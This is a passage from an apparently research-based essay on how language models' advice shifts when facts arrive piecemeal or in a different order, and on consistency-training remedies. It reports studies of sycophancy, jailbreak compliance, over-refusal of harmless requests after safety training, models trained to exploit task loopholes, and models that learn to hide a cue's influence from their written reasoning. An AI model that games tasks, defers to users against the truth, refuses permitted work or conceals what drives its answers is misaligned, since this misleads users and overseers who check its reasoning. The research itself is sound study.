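Laban and Hayashi tested two kinds of reminder on the four right-or-wrong tasks. In one, the user restates every piece in a final message. In the other, the user repeats all the earlier pieces at every turn.

| Delivery | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| Pieces joined in a new conversation | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
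| One piece per turn, all restated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| All earlier pieces repeated at every turn | 61.8 | 65.3 |

Restating everything at the end closed 44% of the gap between piecemeal and whole delivery for GPT-4o-mini, and 52% for GPT-4o. Repetition at every turn closed 31% and 18%, respectively. The final restatement had some advantages beyond repetition, because it told the model that its earlier answers were wrong and gave it another attempt. It also depends on knowing which turn will be the last, which nobody knows in advance outside an experiment.

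Joining the pieces in a new conversation closed about 93% of the gap for both models. Restating the facts at the end of the old conversation gives a model a similar list, but scores were 14 to 18 points lower than in a new conversation. So the old conversation lowers scores even when a complete list of the facts follows it. A new conversation removes both the model's mistakes and the scattered messages, whereas Li and colleagues removed only the model's replies.

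Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to ask the model to consolidate everything they have said, then take the result to a new conversation. The benefit depends on how good the consolidated message is. Liu and colleagues' rewriting method raised GPT-5.2's score from 48.5 to 72.6, closing a little under 60% of the gap. Its rules included using only facts the user had supplied and ignoring the model's replies and speculation. An ordinary summary barely helped GPT-4o-mini, raising its score from 53.6 to 54.7.

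Discarding every reply would cause trouble in real conversations because users refer back to earlier ones. Huang and colleagues describe a user who asked for references and then wrote that "the second one" did not work, which makes no sense without the earlier reply. In their tests, one-sentence summaries of old replies often worked at least as well as the full text.

Warning a model that the user would probably reveal the request over several turns raised scores by only about 1%. General instructions to be careful or impartial also had little effect on the criminal cases.

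### What does averaging over orders cost?

Once all the facts are available, a developer could present them in several orders, each in a new conversation, and combine the verdicts. Three facts can be ordered in 6 ways, six in 720 and ten in 3,628,800. At one cent per verdict, trying every order would cost $7.20 for six facts and more than $36,000 for ten.

A random sample is much cheaper, and the size it needs hardly depends on the number of facts. Suppose a model would tell Nadia to report her neighbour in a share *p* of all orders. If a developer draws *K* orders at random, the standard error of the estimated share is at most

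√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*K*).

The standard error of the estimated share is at most 10 percentage points for 25 random orders and 5 points for 100. If 70% of all possible orders lead to the same verdict, the majority verdict among 25 random orders will match the majority among all orders about 98% of the time. If only 55% do, it will match about 69% of the time, so the developer should have the model tell Nadia that the decision is close instead of presenting the majority verdict as firm advice.

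A planned set of orders can do better than a random one. With six facts, repeatedly moving the first fact to the end gives six orders in which each fact appears in each position once. Averaging over them cancels any effect of position, provided the effect does not depend on which facts are next to each other. Using one order and its reverse takes only two verdicts, but it cancels only an effect that rises or falls steadily from first to last. A fact near the middle stays near the middle, so it would still get too little weight if the model gave less weight to that part of the list.

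The benefit of averaging across orders also depends on how much order matters within one message. Tennant and colleagues found no clear order effect within a message, so averaging would have changed little on their dilemmas. Order did affect GPT-4o's single ratings of the criminal cases, and averaging would have removed that difference. Averaging would not correct a mistake that the model makes in every order.

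### Hiding the order from the model

Another approach, a 2024 method called set-based prompting, changes how the model processes interchangeable facts. A language model normally receives a position number for each token and a mask that determines which other tokens each token can use. Set-based prompting gives the items in a set the same starting position and masks them from one another, while the text that follows can use all of them. Reordering the items then leaves the computation essentially the same, so a single verdict replaces the average across orderings.

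Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Order Effect* that the method requires access to the model's internals, so outside users cannot apply it to closed models. They also note that it presents text in a form the model did not see in training, which may reduce accuracy. Moral facts create a further difficulty because they often refer to one another. "He apologised the next day" means little if the model cannot connect it to what he did.

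Guan and colleagues tested an easier remedy, putting worked examples in the prompt. GPT-4o-mini had to pick the better of two answers to a question, and swapping the answers lowered its accuracy score from 0.56 to 0.51. With examples, swapping lowered the score more, from 0.55 to 0.48. The examples helped GPT-4o slightly on this task, so their effect is mixed at best.

### Which of these findings apply to moral and safety judgments?

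The way facts were delivered affected results in both maths and moral advice, but the errors seem to go in opposite directions. A model that sticks to "three hours" after learning about the melting gives too much weight to its early answer, whereas the models in Tennant and colleagues' dilemmas favoured the later reason. Models may still build on their early answers in longer moral conversations, where they have had time to develop and defend a position.

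Tennant and colleagues provide direct evidence that putting the facts together helps with moral advice. Their dilemmas showed a clear order effect over two turns and none in one message. But they always began with the complete message and did not test consolidating a finished two-turn conversation and asking again, so the benefit of doing this is an inference. That inference is fairly safe if the user writes the new message. If a model writes it, its ordering and emphasis of the reasons might bring back the bias that the new conversation was meant to remove.

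Repeating every earlier fact at each turn looks less suitable for moral questions than for maths. If Nadia mentions the barking first and repeats it when she adds the bereavement, the model reads about the barking twice and might give it more weight. That could offset a recency effect or replace it with a primacy effect. The experiments on maths and code can't show which would happen, because repeating the number of snowballs in a maths problem doesn't make it count for more.

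For safety decisions, the evidence on joining the pieces is mixed. Joining them often failed to weaken the jailbreaks in *M2S*, but Pramod and colleagues' monitor caught more harmful tasks when it read the whole conversation. Restating the facts at the end also comes too late if the model has already given dangerous help. A developer could instead have a second model rewrite the user's messages as one request before every reply. This would extend Liu and colleagues' method well beyond the tasks they tested, and the rewrite might leave out an odd remark from an early turn that was the only warning sign.

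## When should the order of disclosure matter?

Rewriting a conversation as a single message discards the order in which the user disclosed the facts. The user loses nothing if that order only distorted the model's verdict, but the rewrite removes evidence if the order revealed something about the case or the user. We need a standard for distinguishing these situations before we call a change of verdict an error.

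### Why Bayes' rule ignores order

A juror who follows Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of guilt by one factor for each fact. Suppose the juror starts with even odds. One fact is four times as likely if the defendant is guilty, and another is twice as likely if the defendant is innocent.

| Order | Start | After one fact | After both facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating fact first | 1:1 (50%) | 4:1 (80%) | 2:1 (67%) |
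| Exonerating fact first | 1:1 (50%) | 1:2 (33%) | 2:1 (67%) |

The juror's belief differs halfway through but is the same at the end, even when the facts are related. If two witnesses discussed the robbery before testifying, whoever testifies second adds less than they would have alone, but their combined testimony has the same force in either order.

Nadia's question is different because she already knows about the barking and the bereavement and wants to know which matters more. The bereavement may make the barking easier to forgive, but it does so because both facts are true, whichever she mentions first.

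A tester can also check whether a model's judgment changes by the right amount. *BASIL* (2025), a method for measuring how far models defer to users, asks a model for a probability before and after it sees new evidence, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate what the second probability should be given the first. A model can pass this check even if its first probability was unreasonable. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* tests how models combine evidence. It pairs a finding with one that is identical except that the effect runs the other way, and compares their joint influence with what their separate influences predict.

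Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, offer a formula for how models depart from Bayes' rule. They measured how open-weight models' answers changed after a tool or user proposed one. In nine models doing arithmetic, the model's initial leaning kept only 0.20 to 0.65 of its weight, whereas Bayes' rule would keep all of it. Each new message therefore reduces the weight of everything before it. At a weight of 0.5, the model in effect takes the square root of its current odds before taking the next fact into account. In the juror's case, it would end at odds of 1:1 with the incriminating fact first and about 2.8:1 with the exonerating fact first. Kawada and Kellis found order effects of the kind their formula predicts. They did not test moral questions, but the recency effect of a model that worked this way would be unjustified, because the earlier fact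 would lose weight only for coming first.

### When the evidence is uncertain

Bayes' rule assumes that the juror becomes certain of each fact. *Conditionalization*, an entry for *The Blackwell Companion to Epistemology*, gives the example of a cloth in dim light that may be green, blue or even purple. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a more general rule for such cases in 1965. If *E* is the uncertain fact, the new probability of any claim *A* is

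*P*new(*A*) = *P*old(*A* | *E*) · *P*new(*E*) + *P*old(*A* | not *E*) · *P*new(not *E*).

Suppose a thief appears in two blurry video clips and the defendant owns a green coat. The juror thinks guilt is 80% likely if the thief's coat was green and 20% likely if it was not. After clip A, the juror is 80% sure that the coat was green, so the probability of guilt is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. After clip B, the juror is only 30% sure, and the probability of guilt falls to 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38. If the juror watches clip B first and each clip still leads to the same percentage, the probability of guilt is 0.38 after clip B and 0.68 after clip A. The later clip determines the final probability because its percentage replaces the earlier one, which *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) describes as the second piece of evidence overwriting the first.

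Philosophers disagree about whether this is a defect in the rule. Wagner, in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability*, argues that the complaint rests on a mistake, which Rudolf Carnap pointed out to Jeffrey in the late 1950s. The 30% reflects everything the juror knows by then, including clip A. Clip B must therefore divide the odds of a green coat by about 9 to bring the juror down from 80% to 30%, but only by about 2.3 to bring the juror down from 50%. Since the two sequences contain clips of different strength, they should be expected to end differently.

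Hartry Field's 1978 repair describes each clip by how much it multiplies the odds. The odds of a green coat start even. Clip A multiplies them by 4 and clip B by 3/7, so they end at 12:7 in either order, and the probability of guilt ends at 58%. Daniel Garber objected in 1980 that repeating an experience would then drive the juror toward certainty. Three viewings of clip A would make a green coat 98% likely, although the juror has seen only one blurry clip. Wagner replies that Field's mathematics also works if the multiplier measures what the juror learns rather than the effect of a physical stimulus. A repeat viewing that teaches the juror nothing can then have a multiplier of 1.

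Lange (2000), in *Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative?*, also defends the rule, arguing that swapping the juror's percentages does not swap the experiences behind them. David Christensen and Jonathan Weisberg see a problem with moving the argument to experiences. If each experience has a fixed effect, background beliefs cannot change its force, yet a juror who knows that the camera has a green tint should give clip A less weight. Cassell (2019), in *Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism*, concludes that Lange's defence fails: either the rule is defective because its inputs do not commute, or the inputs that do commute are the wrong kind.

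The parties mostly disagree about how to describe the evidence. Wagner considers it uncontroversial that learning exactly the same things in the opposite order should lead to the same belief. So the dispute does little to justify a model reaching different verdicts when it's given the same plain statements in a different order.

Two rules for updating on uncertain evidence explain why the last message should sometimes override earlier ones. Jacobs (2018), in *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind*, imagines someone who reads a medical test in the dark and is 80% sure it is positive. The disease affects 1% of people, and the test is positive for 90% of those who have it and 5% of those who don't. If 80% is the reader's overall confidence in a positive result, Jeffrey's rule puts the chance of disease at 12%. If 80% measures only how strongly the glimpse suggests a positive result, the reader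 must also allow for how rare positive results are, and Judea Pearl's rule gives 3%. The order of updates can change the result under Jeffrey's rule but not under Pearl's. Jacobs suggests using Jeffrey's rule to correct a belief and Pearl's to add evidence, but admits that this guidance is vague.

In a conversation, it is often clear whether a new message corrects an earlier one or adds to it. If Nadia writes that the dog barks every night and then that she meant once a week, the second message should replace the first. If she gives two reasons that describe different facts, neither should replace the other.

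### What the order can reveal

Order can also carry information when later statements don't correct earlier ones. Jacobs compares "Alice is pregnant; Bob visits Alice" with the same two sentences reversed. Most readers will imagine a different story for each order, although neither version states how the events are connected.

Sometimes the order of events is one of the facts of a case. A child who sees her mother laugh and then scowl learns something different from a child who sees the scowl first, so a tester who reverses the two events changes the case. Reversing Nadia's two reasons changes only the order in which they are told.

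The order of telling can still be evidence about the speaker. Someone may hold back an embarrassing fact until after hearing the advice, or save the most important point for last. Let *H* be a hypothesis about the case or the speaker, *F* the facts and *d* the way the speaker delivered them. Bayes' rule then gives

odds of *H* = prior odds × [*P*(*F* | *H*) / *P*(*F* | not *H*)] × [*P*(*d* | *F*, *H*) / *P*(*d* | *F*, not *H*)].

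The last factor is the evidence about *H* that comes from how the facts are delivered. If people deliver the same facts in the same way whether or not *H* is true, this factor equals 1 and the order should make no difference.

This justification is weak because a listener can read almost anything into the order of disclosure. A reason that comes last might be the decisive one, an afterthought or an excuse, and these readings support different verdicts. Someone who picks the reading after seeing the verdict can justify any change that reordering produces.

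In experiments such as Tennant and colleagues', every dilemma appears in both orders, so the order carries no information about the case. The model isn't told this, and it might be giving later reasons more weight out of a habit that works with real users. A tester could check by telling the model that a computer shuffled the reasons. If the recency effect persisted, an inference about the speaker could no longer justify it.

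*What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) separates how models respond to the reliability of sources, which is relevant to their decisions, from how they respond to the order of the text. Changing the order alone moved the decisions of two 27-billion-parameter models by 41.8 and 26.7 percentage points. These effects fell to 16.0 and 11.7 points after a sham change to the prompt, which served as a control for organising the evidence by source. Since the effects shrank so much without the evidence being better organised, the models were probably not drawing a careful inference from the order.

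### Provisional verdicts

A verdict halfway through a case should often differ from the verdict at the end. If a juror hears the exonerating fact first and incriminating facts later, they should lean toward innocence after 33% of the case and toward guilt after 67%. A tester who counted this reversal as a fault would be penalising the juror for responding to new evidence.

But this justifies different verdicts at different times, whereas a flip rate between deliveries compares final verdicts. By the end, both jurors have heard the same facts, so the difference between their provisional verdicts should have disappeared.

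A provisional verdict is also a poor basis for the final one. Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, tests people on prior sufficiency, the Bayesian property that the latest belief summarises all the earlier information. A precise probability can do that in simple cases, but a verdict like "Report him" leaves out whether the decision was close and which facts it depended on. A model that has already told Nadia to report her neighbour should therefore reconsider the facts, which are still in its context, rather than merely adjust its earlier answer.

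### Learning from an earlier case

When people judge several cases in a row, an earlier case may teach them something about a later one. Horne and Livengood, in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism* (2017), therefore divide order effects into two types. A genuine ordering effect appears in judgments made after people have seen all the material. An updating effect appears in judgments made before they have seen everything, when one group has seen something that the others have not. Most of the trolley experiments measured updating effects, because participants rated each case before reading the next.

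Horne and Livengood argue that an updating effect alone is no reason to distrust a judgment, though the judgment may be unreliable for other reasons. For example, a story about a surgeon who kills a patient for organs may persuade someone to give up the belief that it is always right to kill one person to save five, and they may then judge Switch differently. Horne and Livengood describe research that used such a transplant dilemma to change people's moral beliefs. The researchers hid it among other dilemmas so that participants would be less likely to adjust their answers just to make them consistent.

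They add that if we distrusted every judgment that shows an order effect, we would also have to distrust perception, memory and testimony. That seems right, but it answers only the claim that any order effect makes a judgment untrustworthy. A large effect on a common kind of judgment can still be a reason for caution, even when small or rare effects are not.

Learning is also a weak explanation when people already know the cases. Philosophers familiar with the trolley problem shifted as much as others did, though two familiar stories probably taught them little. An experimenter could separate learning from order by asking for both verdicts again at the end, when both groups have seen both cases and could have learned the same things from them. If a model's final verdicts still depended on which case came first, the difference would be an ordering effect.

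### Should a first verdict bind the second?

Someone who has judged one case has a reason to judge similar cases the same way. For example, a manager who excuses one employee's late report and punishes another employee for the same thing owes the second an explanation. On this view, the first verdict may properly influence the second.

However, consistency doesn't determine which verdict to change. A person who rejects Push and then notices its similarity to Switch could reject both or reconsider Push. If people always keep their first verdict, their principle depends on which case they happened to see first. Courts have a further reason to follow precedent, because people make plans based on earlier rulings. Similarly, a user may have acted on the model's first answer. If Nadia has already complained to the landlord, her situation has changed, and she now has to decide whether to withdraw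 the complaint.

A chat model also has to treat different users alike. If users ask about the same two cases in different orders, a model that sticks to its first verdict will be consistent within each conversation but give different people opposite advice.

### A request whose purpose emerges gradually

In the earlier lock example, the user asks for help and only then mentions that a former partner still lives in the flat. Another user might disclose this at the start. Even if the two conversations contain the same sentences, they can provide different evidence, because the delay may indicate something about the user's intent.

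Suppose, as an invented example, that one in ten users in this situation intends to shut the partner out unlawfully. If 30% of those users mention the partner only after receiving the instructions, compared with 10% of the others, late mention triples the odds of a bad purpose, raising its probability from 10% to 25%. If both groups mention the partner late equally often, the probability stays at 10%. Late mention could even be evidence of innocence, since a user with something to hide might rarely mention the partner at all. A developer would need data on how real users talk before treating delay as a warning sign.

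An explanation such as "I'm a nurse" may be weaker evidence after a refusal than at the start, because the refusal gives someone with a harmful aim a motive to invent one. But honest people often explain themselves only when challenged, so there is a limit to how much the timing should count.

New information can also change what an earlier sentence means. A user who mentions having a key to a flat may live there or may have secretly copied the key. Yablo (2026) argues in *Fine-Grained Evidence* that learning how a statement is true can justify a different change in belief from learning only that it is true. A later remark about the partner may therefore change how the model should interpret the earlier one about the key.

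The model must still consider everything the user has disclosed. Whether the user mentions the partner early or late, the final decision has to take account of the person who might be locked out. Having already helped is no reason to continue, but it does change what the model can usefully do. Withholding instructions the user already has achieves little, while a warning about the partner's rights may still help. Similarly, a sign of suicidal intent from fifty messages ago should keep its weight unless something since then has changed its meaning.

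### A test for any change of verdict

The order of disclosure should change a verdict only when it reveals a fact about the case or the speaker that supports the change. A correction meets this test because the order shows which statement the speaker now stands by. Late mention of the partner meets it only if there is evidence that the delay indicates intent.

Nadia's model advised her to report her neighbour only when she mentioned his bereavement first and the barking in a later turn. That order might show which problem was on her mind, but it doesn't show how badly the baby sleeps or how much the neighbour needs his dog. Unless someone can name another fact it reveals, the change in advice is an error.

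## Can training make a model ignore how a question is presented?

A developer can try to train an order effect out of the model instead of rewriting every conversation. Consistency training does this with pairs of prompts that differ only in something that should not affect the answer. In its simplest form, one prompt is clean and the other adds something irrelevant, such as the user's guess at the answer. The developer records the model's reply to the clean prompt, then trains the model to respond the same way to the altered prompt. Nobody has to write correct answers, because the training targets are the model's own replies to the clean prompts.

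Most of the experiments try to reduce jailbreaks or sycophancy, which here means choosing a wrong answer because the user suggested it.

### Matching words or matching activations

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced in 2024, matches the words of the reply. Let *x* be the clean prompt, *x*′ the altered prompt and *y* the original model's reply to *x*. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce the loss

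*L*(θ) = −log *P*θ(*y* | *x*′).

Suppose the clean prompt asks for 2 + 2 and offers "(A) 5" and "(B) 4", and the altered prompt adds that the user likes answer A. The model answers B to the clean prompt. If it gives B a probability of 0.5 on the altered prompt, the loss is 0.69, and if training raises that probability to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.11.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, introduced activation consistency training (ACT), which matches the model's internal state just before it replies. At each layer, the network turns every token into a list of numbers called activations. If *h*θ(*l*, *t*, *x*′) stands for the activations at layer *l* and token *t*, and *h*₀ for those of the original model, the loss is

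*L*(θ) = average over *l* and *t* of ‖*h*θ(*l*, *t*, *x*′) − *h*₀(*l*, *t*, *x*)‖².

The average covers every layer, but only the tokens at the end that are identical in both prompts. Irpan and colleagues first tested whether this could work by copying the clean prompt's activations into a small model, Gemma 2 2B, as it read the altered prompt. The model then resisted the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. ACT trains a model to produce similar activations without the copying.

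### Fewer jailbreaks, more refusals

Irpan and colleagues trained four open-weight Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash separately against sycophancy and against jailbreaks. These are the results for Gemini.

| Measure | Before | After BCT | After ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisted the user's wrong answer | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |
| Complied with jailbreaks, ClearHarm test | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
| Complied with jailbreaks, WildguardTest | 47.2% | 8.4% | 24.0% |
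| Answered harmless requests, XSTest | 89.5% | 77.9% | 81.4% |
| Answered harmless requests, WildJailbreak | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

BCT nearly eliminated compliance on ClearHarm, but the model then refused about a quarter of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak (it answered 73.1%). Those requests are written to resemble harmful ones, so the model would refuse far fewer in ordinary use. There were only 105 of them, so the 73.1% is uncertain by about nine points either way. The side effect was smaller in Gemma 3 27B, where BCT cut compliance on ClearHarm from 76.4% to 11.0% and answers to the harmless WildJailbreak requests from 97.1% to 89.4%. The researchers expect that adding examples of harmless requests to the training data would reduce the problem, but they did not test this.

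Gemini had little sycophancy to remove. In Gemma 3 27B, resistance to wrong suggestions rose from 67.8% to about 80% with either method.

BCT fixes its target replies before training, so the model may be trained on replies it would no longer write. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) have the model write a new reply to the altered prompt at every step. A frozen copy of the original model reads the clean prompt and scores each token of that reply by how likely it would have been to produce that token. Across three models, sycophancy averaged 15.4% before training, 11.2% after BCT-style training and 8.1% after the new method. The new method also largely avoided the losses of general ability that BCT-style training caused, including a 28-point drop on a maths test.

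### Matching how often a behaviour occurs

For moral advice, a developer may want the same verdict from two prompts without wanting the same wording. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, train only on how often the model shows a chosen behaviour. They sample many replies to each prompt and mark each reply *T* = 1 if it shows the behaviour and *T* = 0 if it does not. If *p* is the behaviour's rate on the altered prompt and *p*₀ its rate on the clean one, each reply to the altered prompt earns the reward

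*r* = −(*p* − *p*₀)(*T* − *p*).

Suppose the model picks the user's favourite answer in 40% of samples on the altered prompt and 5% on the clean one. A reply that picks it gets a reward of −(0.40 − 0.05)(1 − 0.40) = −0.21, and any other reply gets −(0.40 − 0.05)(0 − 0.40) = +0.14. Reinforcement learning then makes the model pick the user's favourite answer less often on the altered prompt. As the two rates approach each other, both rewards shrink to zero, so training does not push the model to pick that answer less often than it did on the clean prompt.

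Rate matching needs few questions but many replies to each. Imran and colleagues used 64 questions and sampled 128 replies to each of the two versions of a question, or 16,384 replies per pass through the data. BCT needed at least 2,000 questions to have a significant effect.

They trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT OSS 20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, on prompts containing one cue, an argument for a wrong answer, and then tested them on that cue and five others. BCT worked better than rate matching on the training cue. On the other five, the two methods did equally well in Llama, but only rate matching reduced the cues' average influence in GPT OSS 20B.

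### Can a model learn to hide an influence?

The clean prompt contains no cue, so the clean reply doesn't mention one. If BCT trains a model to reproduce that reply in full, it also trains the model not to mention the cue. The model might then stop writing "you suggested B" in its reasoning while still choosing B because of the suggestion. Anyone checking the reasoning for undue influence would miss the suggestion's effect.

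Imran and colleagues counted how often the model mentioned the cue on questions where adding it had switched the model's answer to the one the cue pointed to. After BCT, both models mentioned the training cue much less often, and the same was true on average across the other cues. After rate matching, neither model mentioned any of the other cues significantly less often, though GPT OSS 20B did mention the training cue less often.

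This measure can exaggerate how often a model hides a cue's influence. The researchers sampled one reply with the cue and one without, so some answers switched by chance, and in those cases there was no influence to mention. If training removes most of the cue's real influence, a larger share of the remaining switches are due to chance, and mentions become rarer even if the model hides nothing. But in GPT OSS 20B, BCT did not significantly change the average switch rate on the five other cues, and mentions of those cues still fell, so hiding is the more likely explanation there.

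BCT also made GPT OSS 20B more susceptible to one cue, the only one that took more than one turn. The researchers wrote a wrong answer into the conversation as the model's own first reply, then asked the model to reason step by step without anchoring on that reply. After BCT on single-message prompts, the model ended up giving the planted answer significantly more often. One cue in one model is limited evidence, but a planted first answer closely resembles an intermediate judgment. Training that makes a model steadier within one message could therefore make it depend more on its own earlier judgments.

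### Do the gains carry over?

In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to other parts of the network and to four more problems. One new method matches attention, which determines how much each token draws on the others, and another matches activations inside the blocks that process each token separately. Both reduced sycophancy more than BCT did.

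BCT did better on problems that develop over a conversation. In one test, a user rejected Gemma 3 27B's answers for up to 20 turns, and a judge model rated how frustrated each reply sounded from 0 to 10. BCT lowered the average score on maths puzzles from 4.50 to 0.54, while all three methods that match internal states made the model's replies worse. The researchers suggest that matching the model's state on shared parts of the prompt does little to fix a fault that appears in the replies themselves.

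In another test, the prompt listed harmless biographical facts that together pointed to a person such as Hitler. Before BCT, the model sometimes answered as that person. After BCT on facts about Hitler alone, it stopped doing so for all 44 people and characters tested. This is some evidence that consistency training can counter the cumulative influence of individually harmless statements.

Fixing one problem sometimes worsened another. The model that responded more calmly to rejection after BCT also complied with 87% of harmful requests in a jailbreak test, up from 49%. Gautam and colleagues suggest that it had learned to keep engaging under pressure, which helps when a user rejects a correct answer but not when the model should refuse.

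*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compares BCT, ACT, attention matching and rate matching on the same data, using Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Earlier evaluations used only cues that pointed to wrong answers. Gupta and colleagues also tested cues that pointed to correct answers, and found that training reduced the influence of both kinds by about the same amount. Before training, both models followed each kind of cue on more than half of the questions they otherwise got wrong, and afterwards they followed both kinds far less often.

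The training's effectiveness also depended on where the cue appeared. In the original training, every cue came before the question. When a cue came at the end of the prompt instead, ACT and attention matching removed less than a tenth of its harmful influence, and BCT made Llama slightly worse. Using cues in four positions during BCT made it effective against cues at the end too, but in Llama it halved the benefit for cues at the start.

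These findings suggest that training meant to remove a recency effect could fail or cause new errors, depending on where the misleading material appears. If it always comes last in training, the model may learn to discount late messages in general. It could then ignore a late fact that should change its answer, such as that the former partner still lives in the flat. If the misleading material always comes first, the training may do little to reduce the recency effect.

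### What if the clean answer is already wrong?

BCT and ACT treat the model's behaviour on the clean prompt as the standard. Irpan and colleagues therefore trained only on harmful requests that the model already refused when asked directly. Without this filter, the training could make a model consistently unsafe.

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested consistency training on models they had first given a fault. They made some models sycophantic by training them to confirm users' correct answers to maths problems, after which the models also confirmed incorrect ones. ACT raised the rate of sycophancy by a further 18.8 percentage points on average, and only 2 of 20 runs reduced it. BCT raised it by 10.0 points, but the results varied too much between runs for this increase to be statistically significant.

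ACT and BCT reduced other faults. In models trained to exploit loopholes in their tasks, they reduced the behaviour by 55.2 and 48.5 points respectively. Africa and Mani suggest that exploiting loopholes takes many forms that break down when the prompt changes, whereas agreeing with the user is a simple habit that persists.

They explain the growth in sycophancy by noting that these models' replies to clean prompts were often sycophantic already. This is plausible but incomplete, because the clean prompt in their sample pair only asks for a greatest common divisor and includes no answer from the user for the model to agree with. It is also unclear how large the danger is for ordinary chat models. Across the methods tested, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in base Llama models but had almost no net effect in the versions trained to follow instructions.

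### When no version is the clean one

A developer can make a clean prompt by removing a user's stated opinion, but neither order of Nadia's reasons is clean. Rate matching can work without a clean version. Imran and colleagues point out that a developer can use all the versions as the reference and pull each one toward their average, although they did not test this variant.

Suppose Nadia's model recommends reporting the neighbour at the rates below. These rates average 30%. The last two columns are calculated from the reward formula with *p*₀ = 0.30.

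| Delivery | Rate of "report" | Reward for "report" | Reward for "do not report" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message, bereavement last | 20% | +0.08 | −0.02 |
| One message, barking last | 20% | +0.08 | −0.02 |
| Two turns, bereavement last | 10% | +0.18 | −0.02 |
| Two turns, barking last | 70% | −0.12 | +0.28 |

Training lowers the rate in the last delivery and raises it in the other three. For *k* deliveries *d* of the same facts, it reduces

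½ Σ*d* (*P*(report | *d*) − *P̄*)²,

where *P̄* is the average of the *k* probabilities. This quantity is zero exactly when the model is path independent on the deliveries in the set. For verdicts on a scale, such as the nine points that Tennant and colleagues used, Imran and colleagues describe a version that matches the whole distribution of scores.

No published experiment appears to have trained a model this way on moral cases, so the method remains a proposal. Even if training succeeds perfectly, the model will recommend reporting in 30% of its answers however Nadia tells the story, so two users with her problem could still get opposite advice by chance. The 30% is also only the model's average rate before training, which may not reflect the better judgment. A developer who trusts the one-message verdicts more could use those as the reference instead, as in training on sharded conversations.

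The average could also drift during training, because a model that never recommends reporting satisfies the formula as well as one that recommends it 30% of the time. Imran and colleagues offer an optional extra reward that holds each reference rate near its starting value. But if every delivery is a reference, this reward would preserve the differences training is meant to remove. A developer would instead have to hold the *average* near its starting value.

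A model can also become consistent by avoiding the question. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a model to treat matched left-wing and right-wing topics alike, another task in which neither version is clean. They found that rewarding balance alone pushed the model toward hedging and refusal, so they multiplied the reward for balance by a reward for helpfulness. An evasive reply then earned little, however balanced it was. On their measures, balance rose from 20.9% to 61.5% and helpfulness from 51.6% to 95.1%.

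Nadia's model could similarly learn to reply "it depends" to everyone. Penalising that reply would prevent this, but some dilemmas are close, and the penalty would push the model to sound more certain than it should. Holding the share of undecided replies near its original level may be better.

BCT and ACT are harder to adapt. BCT would copy a whole reply from one delivery to another, which could carry over phrases such as "as you just mentioned" that no longer fit. ACT matches activations only on the identical text at the end of two prompts, and when Nadia's reasons are reordered, that text may be little more than her final question.

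The developer also has to choose which deliveries to train on. With 128 samples each, Nadia's four deliveries need 512 replies, but a case with five facts has 1,920 deliveries and would need 245,760. Training would have to use a subset of the deliveries, and the results from Gupta and colleagues suggest that this subset should put each kind of fact in many positions. It should leave out pairs in which the order carries information, such as when a later message corrects an earlier one.

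### Shuffling the facts or redesigning the model

Training on shuffled examples is a less direct approach. *Towards Order Fairness* (2026) points out that this treats each order as a separate example and never penalises the model for giving different answers to different orders. Training this way also requires a known right answer, which most moral dilemmas lack.

Another option is to hide the order from the model, as set-based prompting does. *Set-LLM* (2025) builds this into the network and proves that the output is then the same for any input order. Brown and McIlroy (2025), in *Order Independence With Finetuning*, instead train an existing model on set-based prompts. This improved accuracy and made answers less sensitive to the order of the options in multiple-choice tests.

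Neither approach fully solves the problem of piecemeal disclosure. Hiding the order of Nadia's two messages would still leave the model's reply to the first one in the conversation, and that reply differs between the two orders. Tennant and colleagues also found no clear order effect within one message, where these methods would work best.

### The nearest test on moral judgments

*Consistency Is Not Validity* comes closest to testing the proposal, though its training did not reward agreement between versions. The researchers took 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and had a small Gemma model write competing arguments about each. The model then judged the arguments in pairs, and the researchers rewarded the ones it preferred. Training made the model's verdicts more consistent when the answer options switched places, but did not clearly improve its moral judgment. When each side of a conflict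 told the story, the model sided with both narrators about as often as before (45.3% before training, 44.0% after). Its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

Even the gain in consistency did not extend to a related task. When the trained model judged pairs of arguments written by people, swapping the two arguments reversed its preference in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training. More consistent verdicts when answer options are reordered are therefore weak evidence that a model will handle reordered facts more consistently. An experiment on the proposal would have to test new dilemmas, with the facts ordered and split across messages in ways the training did not include. It should also add late facts that ought to change the advice, because otherwise a model that had learned to ignore late messages would get a perfect score.

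## Can a model be trained to judge from pieces as it judges from the whole?

A model that solves a problem given in one message but fails when the same facts arrive over several turns already has the ability it needs. A developer can try to bring that ability out by training the model on piecemeal conversations. Four research groups have done this since late 2025 to reduce the loss of accuracy that Laban and colleagues measured. They worked on maths, programming and similar tasks with right answers, and none tested moral verdicts.

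### One copy reads the whole problem, the other reads the pieces

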